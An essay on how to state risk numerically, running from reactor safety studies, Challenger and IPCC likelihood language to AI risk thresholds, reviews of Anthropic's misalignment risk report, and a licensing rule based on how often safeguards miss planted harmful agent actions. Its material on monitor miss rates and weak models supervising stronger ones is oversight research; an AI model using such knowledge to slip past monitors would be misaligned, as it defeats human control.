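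Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. Regulators had concentrated on sudden breaks in the largest pipes, but Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. Their analysis had identified the right kind of accident, even though nobody could rely on its estimate of the total risk.

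We still can't tell from experience whether the total was right. American power reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. If the chance of a core melt were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, we would expect 0.25 melts in that time, and the chance of at least one would be 22%. If it were 1 in 2,000, we would expect 2.5, and the chance of at most one would be 29%. Half a century of operation is therefore compatible with both rates, which differ by a factor of ten.

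The NRC went on to use the method widely, but mostly for comparisons. In 1988 it asked every plant to look for its own weak points. Guidance from 1998 lets an operator propose a change to a plant if it raises the calculated chance of core damage by less than one in a million per year. Larger increases, up to one in 100,000 per year, may be acceptable if the plant's total is low enough. Comparing the risk before and after a change can be more reliable than estimating the total, because many of the errors affect both calculations equally. The operator also has to keep adequate safety margins and several independent layers of protection. The NRC calls these decisions "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based".

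AI developers have less to work with. Pumps and valves have failure records, and a valve doesn't behave differently because it is being tested.

### The two estimates for the space shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, found that people at NASA disagreed about the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight. Working engineers tended to put it at about 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

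The engineers' figure was consistent with the record of earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25 of which had failed. Feynman thought special care might reduce the failure rate to somewhat below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

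NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of at least two losses was 39% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about one in a million if the risk was 1 in 100,000.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) mentions *Challenger* as a disastrous decision based on unjustifiably precise estimates. Bloomfield and Rushby are right that engineers had serious worries about how the booster seals would behave in the cold, and that no figure expressed those worries. But the engineers' estimate that about 1 in 100 flights would fail was also a number, and a good one. The managers' mistake was to use a figure, 1 in 100,000, that no failure record supported, though stating it allowed Feynman to show how absurd it was.

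### Proposals for numerical limits on AI risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. Most of the resulting thresholds describe capabilities, such as the ability to substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a proxy for risk, because the risk also depends on who has access to the model, what they want and what safeguards are in place.

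Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed in 2024 that companies also set risk thresholds, which limit the probability of a given amount of harm. For example, a company might decide that its models may not add more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills 1,000 people. They thought estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable for these thresholds to determine decisions directly, so they suggested using them to help choose capability thresholds, which are easier to test. This is sensible because a company then has to explain why a capability matters, but doesn't have to pretend that anyone can measure the resulting risk to within a factor of ten.

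Others have tried to improve the estimates. In December 2025 Steve Barrett, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, working with the nonprofit SaferAI, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They split each attack into steps, as Rasmussen's team did with accidents. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, then estimated how a given benchmark score would affect the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Cyberattacks are common enough that researchers can compare such a model with actual losses, which nobody can do for a loss of control over AI.

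In 2025, Max Tegmark and three co-authors suggested a more ambitious calculation, which would estimate the probability that a race to build superhuman AI ends with people losing control of it. They called this probability the "Compton constant" after the physicist Arthur Compton, who recalled accepting a risk of about three in a million that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. To work towards an estimate, they had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in four games. When the gap in skill was large, the weaker models succeeded between 9% and 52% of the time, a more than fivefold difference depending on the game. These success rates were measured, but applying them to the control of superhuman AI requires the kind of interpretation that Strauch warned about.

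In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute told Anthropic to "Replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative and risk-tied ones", and asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for measurable thresholds. Being quantitative and being tied to risk are different requirements. A compute threshold is quantitative but only loosely tied to risk, while a rule such as "stop if the model gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen" is closely tied to risk but contains no number. Companies can meet the demand for a number most easily by choosing something easy to count.

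Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests that a model passes or fails. They also found that benchmark designers sometimes present this share as the probability of unsafe behaviour. Engineers of industrial safety systems set target probabilities of dangerous failure. In the strictest class, a safety system that is rarely needed may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is called on. But a model that fails 1 in 10,000 benchmark prompts has not met that standard, because the prompts are not a random sample of what people will ask it, and an attacker will look for prompts that make it fail.

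Crossing a threshold also needs to have a consequence. The Future of Life Institute criticized xAI for having no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about releasing the model. More precise thresholds would not fix this. The institute also asked OpenAI to make its thresholds externally enforceable. This would probably matter more than making them numerical, since a company can change a numerical threshold as easily as a verbal one.

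### What a number would have added to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" previously. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument consists of eight claims, most of them graded in words. One is that hidden, severe misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely", and another is that if such misalignment exists, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

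Three METR researchers reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

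Numbers would have made Anthropic's grades easier to interpret. The table below combines the two quoted claims, using percentages a reasonable person might assign to them.

| "Very unlikely" | "Somewhat likely to be mitigated" | Misaligned and not mitigated |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 0.25% |
| 5% | 60% | 2% |
| 10% | 55% | 4.5% |

The chance of catastrophe would be lower than the figures in the last column, since a misaligned model might be unable to cause one or might never try. Even so, the result varies by a factor of 18 depending on how a reader interprets the same words. With numbers, a reader could have checked whether the eight claims together justify "low", and how much more risk "low" means than the earlier "very low".

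But a single number would have hidden the main disagreement. Suppose Anthropic and the reviewers had both put the risk at 0.5%, but Anthropic thought it could hardly exceed 1% and the reviewers thought it could be 10%. Their best guesses would match, as their verbal estimates did, and only the ranges would show why the reviewers found the evidence inadequate. The Lewis group had made the same kind of objection to the Reactor Safety Study, criticizing its error bands rather than its central estimate.

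A number would also have left out the reason for the reviewers' guess. Two models could both have a risk of 0.5% today, one because it is weak and the other because its safeguards work. The first may become dangerous in its next version, while the second may stay safe for longer.

METR's work on another part of the same report shows how a model could cross an agreed threshold while the measured risk is still low. Anthropic sets thresholds for how far its models can automate AI research and development. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from such automation was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed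 the company's early warning threshold. These two findings are consistent because a warning threshold should be crossed before the danger is high. A company therefore shouldn't answer whether it has crossed a threshold by saying that the risk is low.

The reviewers had extensive private data for that work, but readers have much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. If METR had published a percentage, outsiders could not have checked it.

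*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Stating probabilities would make these claims somewhat more precise, but a year without a catastrophe would hardly count against an estimate of 1% or 10%. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. That would help readers judge a company's risk estimate, whether it is a number or a word like "low".

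### Putting a confidence figure on a safety case

Anthropic's claims resemble a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies have long written safety cases for oil platforms and railways. A regulator has to decide how much confidence to place in a safety case, and since the 1990s researchers have proposed ways to calculate it. An assessor assigns a confidence level to each piece of evidence, and a formula combines these levels into one for the conclusion.

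In the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such methods. Where they could, they reproduced each method's own example, changed it slightly and looked for absurd results. Nine of the twelve methods produced them. Two of the others had no example they could reproduce, and the third's example didn't suit this test.

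Zhao and colleagues illustrated one method with a simple safety case: engineers have eliminated hazards A and B, and those are the only hazards, so the system is safe. In the original example, the assessor is 85% confident that the list is complete. Graydon and Holloway changed only that figure.

| Confidence that the list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
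| 85% | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

An assessor who is almost certain that the engineers have missed a hazard should not be 86% confident that the system is safe. The three results lie on a straight line:

confidence in safety = 86.4% + 3.6% × confidence in the list

The assessor's view of how complete the list is can therefore change the answer by at most 3.6 percentage points. The three decimals in the results make this harder to notice because they suggest a carefully tuned calculation. Missing hazards are a central worry with AI, so a formula like this would be least sensitive to the problem most likely to make an AI safety case wrong.

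Graydon and Holloway objected that hardly anyone had tested whether the methods give trustworthy answers. They did not conclude that probability theory was at fault. The only evidence they found was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey in which 13 of 21 experts agreed that one method would make assessments more accurate. They also noted that few of the proposals explain how to use the result, so a regulator given a figure of 80% still doesn't know whether that is enough to approve the system. They suggested checking whether different assessors get similar figures for the same argument, and whether systems with higher figures later have fewer accidents.

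Bloomfield and Rushby answered the critique nine years later. In their approach, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound and look for anything that might defeat it, and only then calculate. They would reject the case with the hopeless hazard list before any arithmetic. Their calculation also handles it better, because it multiplies the confidence that engineers have dealt with the listed hazards (90%) by the confidence that the list is complete. This gives 89.9% when the latter is 99.9%, and 76.5% when it is 85%. For the hopeless list it gives 0.09%. (They print 0.009%, because they copied the NASA input of 0.1% as 0.01%.)

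Their reply is convincing for this example, but less so for another NASA objection, that results can depend on how an author divides up the hazards. Suppose an argument has two parts, with confidences of 95% and 50%. The plain average is 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger part into ten, each still at 95%, the average of all eleven rises to 90.9%, although the system hasn't changed. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, and say that confidence in each of the ten would be lower than in the whole. That may be true of a test campaign cut into ten smaller ones. But if the parts are hazards, confidence in each should be at least as high as in the whole, because engineers can't have dealt with all ten hazards without dealing with each one. A weighted average would solve the problem by giving each of the ten parts a tenth of the original weight, but then someone has to justify the weights.

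Bloomfield and Rushby have also dropped their own method of multiplying the confidences in all the parts of an argument, after finding that the result was always very low. A hundred independent claims at 99% each give only 37%. They now recommend using numbers mainly to compare arguments and to decide where more evidence would be worth gathering, while still using logical review to judge whether an argument is acceptable. This is close to how the NRC uses its risk figures.

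They also describe a simple formula that is very useful for judging a numerical risk limit:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose a developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million. A regulator is 99% confident that the argument is correct and would put the chance at 10% if it were wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Lowering the developer's figure to one in a billion would make almost no difference. Even with that lower figure, the regulator would need to be 99.999% confident in the argument to bring the overall risk down to about one in a million, or the developer would have to limit the damage that could follow if the argument failed.

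## Writing a proposal with no more mathematics than it needs

A writer can avoid most of the problems described so far by starting with the decision and adding mathematics only where the decision needs it. That takes six steps.

1. Name the decision. "Make AI agents safer" is a goal, while "require a licence before anyone deploys this kind of agent" is a decision.
2. Say which quantity would change the decision. If no plausible value would change it, leave the quantity out.
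3. Choose the simplest form that supplies the quantity.
4. Show every input and its source, and label guesses as guesses.
5. Vary the inputs together and see whether the decision changes.
6. State what result would prove the claim wrong.

Climate scientists have useful advice on the third step. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks authors writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, to match the form of each finding to what they know. This table simplifies that advice and adds invented examples about an AI agent that handles refunds.

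| What the writer knows | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can measure the quantity yet | A description of the evidence | "Two shops reported that customers tricked the agent, but nobody has studied how often" |
| Only the direction of an effect | A sentence | "Fewer wrong refunds go out when staff check the large ones" |
| A rough size | A power of ten | "Wrong refunds cost thousands of dollars a month, not millions" |
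| The limits | A range | "Between 2% and 4% of refunds are wrong" |
| How likely each value is | A distribution | "The median estimate is 3%, with a 5% chance of more than 6%" |

An ordered list is enough if readers only have to decide what to fix first. A mathematical model is worth building when a quantity depends on several others and readers need to see how.

### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC reports how good its evidence is separately from how likely an outcome is. It grades the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. It uses both grades to judge its confidence in a finding, on a five-level scale from very low to very high. It uses a separate set of terms for likelihood.

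| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A coin toss shows why there are two scales. You can give an ordinary coin a 50% chance of landing heads with very high confidence. You might also say 50% for a coin from a magician's pocket, but only because you don't know which way it is weighted. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express that kind of ignorance.

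IPCC authors reserve likelihood terms mostly for findings that deserve high confidence. Few claims about AI catastrophe would qualify, so a strict IPCC author would write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no probability. That describes the evidence accurately, but it doesn't help a government weigh the risk against the drawbacks of a precaution. A proposal can also give a rough probability, as long as it says in the same sentence how weak the evidence is.

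Readers often misunderstand the IPCC's terms for probability. David Budescu and colleagues tested the terms in 24 countries, and only 27% of people understood them as the IPCC intends, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. The share rose to 40% when people also saw the corresponding numbers. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014) reports that the improvement was similar across languages.

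Experts also disagree about what words like "likely" mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, including one who took it to mean 8%. Even the IPCC's own authors mix its likelihood scale with its confidence scale. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked them what range of probabilities fits "likely". When the term came with high confidence, half of the answers fell within the official range of 66% to 100%. With medium confidence, only 18% did, because the experts moved their ranges towards 50%.

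The best way to prevent misreadings of probability words is to print the numbers beside them every time. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested several ways of doing this with 924 people, using the US intelligence agencies' scale. Putting the numerical range in brackets after the term raised the share of correct interpretations from 32% to 66%. Putting it behind a link or in a pop-up hardly helped, presumably because few people looked.

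### Giving a number its pedigree

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who study how governments use science, proposed a more detailed label in 1990 and named it NUSAP after its five parts. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes the parts.

- **Numeral:** the value itself
- **Unit:** what the value counts or measures
- **Spread:** the range of error
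- **Assessment:** how reliable experts think it is
- **Pedigree:** how somebody produced it

Experts score the pedigree on several five-point scales. These cover how closely a proxy matches the thing of interest, the empirical basis (from a large sample of direct measurements down to "crude speculation"), the rigour of the method, and whether anyone has checked the result independently. The scales are ordinal, so averaging the scores would bring back the relabelling problem of the invented risk formula.

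A Dutch case shows what the pedigree adds. In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands reported that childhood leukaemia was more common near overhead power lines. The government asked its public health institute how many cases the lines would cause if the link was causal, and the institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 a year, out of about 110. Reviewers later found 35 assumptions behind this figure, and the most influential had the weakest pedigree. The most important was that the lines cause leukaemia at all. If they don't, the right number is zero, which is outside the institute's narrow range.

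### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Authors may worry that giving a range will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Some participants read a plain figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

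| Addition to the figure | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A vague sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The changes are in standard deviations, so the range slightly lowered trust in the number and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence lowered trust several times as much. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since readers have learned that it is less certain than it looked. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't lower trust, but it didn't make readers notice any uncertainty either.

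The researchers then ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment answered questions. Some had seen a rate of 3.9% and others "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem less certain but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with 10,519 people in 12 countries. In their second study, in Britain, adding a range of 371 to 1,081 to a forecast of about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day in the coming week did not significantly lower people's trust in the forecast or its source.

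The evidence isn't unanimous. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, a pair of trials published in 2025, adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary lowered its perceived trustworthiness in Norway, but not significantly in the United States. People may well also react worse to a range as wide as a 0.1% to 10% chance of catastrophe than to the range in a forecast for next week. An author who has a range should still print it, because the usual alternative, a vague caveat, did worse in most of these experiments.

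### Sensitivity auditing and the 2020 manifesto

An author can report a number's uncertainty carefully and still have built the wrong model. Saltelli and colleagues therefore proposed sensitivity auditing, which extends sensitivity analysis from a model's inputs to its purpose, its framing and the interests of its builders. (Their title comes from a novel by Alessandro Manzoni in which a priest uses Latin to confuse a young man.) They gave seven rules:

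1. Check whether the mathematics explains the issue or only impresses people.
2. Hunt for hidden assumptions.
3. Check whether the modellers understated the uncertainty of their inputs to get a definite answer.
4. Find the assumptions that matter most before your critics do.
5. Be transparent.
6. Do the right sums, not just the sums right.
7. Vary all the assumptions together, and concentrate on the question the model has to answer.

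The US Department of Energy broke several of these rules in its model of Yucca Mountain, a proposed store for nuclear waste in Nevada. The model had 286 sub-models, and one important input was how fast water seeps down through the rock, which the modellers put at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Then researchers found traces of chlorine from atmospheric nuclear tests at the depth of the store. Water must have carried it there within a few decades, which implied a speed of around three metres a year, 3,000 times the top of the assumed range.

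Saltelli brought these ideas to a wider audience during the pandemic. In *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (2020), he and 21 co-authors, including Porter and Ravetz, asked modellers to mind their assumptions, the temptation to add complexity, how they frame a question, the consequences of publishing a number, and what they don't know. They used the Yucca Mountain model as an example of excess complexity. They also criticised the estimate that 510,000 people in Britain would die if nobody did anything about COVID-19. The modellers who produced it had varied only one input, and that alone gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000.

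In *How does policy modelling work in practice?* (2025), one modeller said their biggest mistake was letting policymakers claim more certainty than the models justified.

But the criticism of the 510,000 figure overlooks the main decision in March 2020, which was whether to act. An estimate of 410,000 deaths would have justified action as much as one of 550,000, so a longer analysis of that range would have taken time without changing the answer. Decisions about how long to close schools were more sensitive to the details, and the manifesto's advice was much more useful for those.

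Demands for more analysis can also be used to prevent any decision. Saltelli and his co-authors acknowledged this in 2012, citing critics who thought a proposed US rule on risk assessment would bog regulators down in the name of transparency. They also cited an account of how industry exaggerated scientific uncertainty to delay a stricter limit on beryllium, a toxic metal. *The utility of infectious disease modelling in informing decisions for outbreak response* (2025) reports that disputes over models have sometimes delayed measures against outbreaks and made modellers reluctant to help. An AI company that opposes a licensing requirement could easily try to delay it by asking for more sensitivity analysis.

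Auditors can also be wrong. The 2012 paper repeats an argument that models had exaggerated AIDS in Africa. One model attributed 250,000 deaths in South Africa to AIDS in 1999, when only 375,000 people there died of any cause, and a later model estimated 92,000. The paper suggests that the epidemic might therefore be less advanced than the United Nations assumed. The first model was badly wrong about 1999, but registered deaths in South Africa nearly doubled between 1997 and 2006, largely because of AIDS.

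The second and fifth steps of the writing procedure partly answer the objection about delay, because they let the author stop the analysis once no plausible input would change the decision.

### Rewriting the invented risk formula

The formula invented earlier to rank AI systems can now go through the whole procedure. Suppose it appears in this proposal:

> Developers must obtain a licence for any AI system with a risk score above 8, where Risk = Capability × Autonomy / Oversight and an expert rates each factor from 1 to 5.

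System X from the earlier example scores exactly 8 and needs no licence, while System Y scores 8.33 and needs one. Relabelling the grades would reverse both decisions.

**The decision** is whether a developer must get a licence before deploying a system. The author has to say what the licence is meant to prevent, which the formula did not specify. Suppose the main worry is AI agents that move money or change computer systems and do damage before anyone can stop them.

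Words can replace most of the formula. "Capability" becomes a list of things the agent can do, and "autonomy" becomes whether a person approves each action. Only "oversight" needs a number. A suitable one is the miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that the developer's safeguards fail to stop in time. The author decides that a miss rate of up to 5% is tolerable in real use, and should defend that figure as an agreed limit.

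Independent testers can measure the miss rate by planting harmful actions among ordinary ones in a copy of the agent's working environment. A range is enough here. The following results are invented. Their 95% ranges, calculated with Wilson's method, account only for sampling error.

| System | Harmful actions missed | Miss rate | 95% range | Range if real misses are twice as common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
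| X | 48 of 400 | 12% | 9% to 16% | 18% to 31% |
| Y, first test | 12 of 400 | 3% | 1.7% to 5.2% | 3.4% to 10.3% |
| Y, longer test | 48 of 1,600 | 3% | 2.3% to 4.0% | 4.5% to 7.9% |

**Does the decision change across the range?** System X's whole range is above 5%, so it needs a licence and more testing would waste money. Y's range after the first test includes 5%, so that test doesn't settle whether Y needs a licence. The longer test brings Y's whole range below 5%.

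But planted actions may be easier to spot than real ones. Y stays below 5% only if real harmful actions are at most about a quarter more likely to get through than planted ones, and nobody knows whether they are. The author therefore guesses that the system could miss real actions twice as often as planted ones, and halves the limit for the test to 2.5%. Under this limit, Y needs a licence too. A system that missed 16 of 1,600 planted actions would not need one, because its range of 0.6% to 1.6% is below the limit.

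In NUSAP terms, Y's result is 3 (numeral), per cent of planted harmful actions (unit), with a spread of 2.3 to 4.0. The assessment is that it is reliable for the test but less so for real use. Its pedigree includes a large direct sample but no check against real incidents. The factor of two has a much worse pedigree, because it is speculation, and the new text says so:

> Developers must get a licence for any AI system that can transfer money or change a live computer system without a person approving each action. A system is exempt if independent testers plant harmful actions in its work and the 95% range for the share that goes unstopped is entirely below 2.5%. We want this share to stay below 5% in real use, and we set the test limit at half that because we guess that harmful actions will go unstopped twice as often in real use as in tests. After a year, auditors will search a random sample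 of exempt systems' logs for harmful actions. If more than 5% went unstopped, our limit was too lenient.

The last two sentences carry out the final step. This wasn't possible in the original proposal because the score didn't predict anything, so no event could show that a score of 8 was the wrong limit.

The rewrite loses some things. The formula could rank any two AI systems, while the new rule only sorts them into two groups. This is a small loss, since the ranking depended on the labels. A bigger loss is that the new rule doesn't cover systems that do harm by giving advice, for example about making a pathogen, which would need a separate rule. The new rule also gives less weight to capability. A very capable agent might find harmful actions that the testers never thought of, and the miss rate would not reflect them. The new rule also takes more work to apply, because an expert could produce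 the old score in an afternoon.

### When to keep a rough number or a formula

The guessed factor of two is the weakest number in the new text, but the author should keep it, because nobody could derive a limit for the test from a sentence such as "real misses may be somewhat more common". The number also commits the author to a specific claim that others can dispute or correct. A critic who thinks real misses are five times as common can object that the limit should be 1%, and the auditors' results can eventually replace both guesses.

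A very uncertain estimate can still be enough to answer a question. Even if the Dutch estimate for power lines were ten times too low, the lines would account for under 5% of childhood leukaemia, so they would not be its main cause.

Publishing a guess is risky because people get used to it. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts stay closer to earlier estimates than the evidence justifies. A guess should therefore be labelled as one and given a date for review. It should also be a round number. Extra digits improved the short-term forecasts of world politics described earlier, but the extra digit in "2.1 times as common" would add nothing here.

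A formula should stay when someone can measure its inputs and the calculation shows readers something they would otherwise miss. The rewritten proposal could use one:

unstopped harmful actions per year = actions per year × share that are harmful × miss rate

Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful. An agent that takes 10 million actions a year with a miss rate of 1% lets through one harmful action a year. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a year with a miss rate of 10% lets through one every hundred years. The new rule would probably exempt the first agent and require a licence for the second, although the first lets through a hundred times as many harmful actions.

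The share of harmful actions is hard to measure, but it doesn't affect the comparison if it is the same for both agents. Developers can count the actions, and the testers already measure the miss rate. The proposal should therefore include this formula and base the exemption on both figures.
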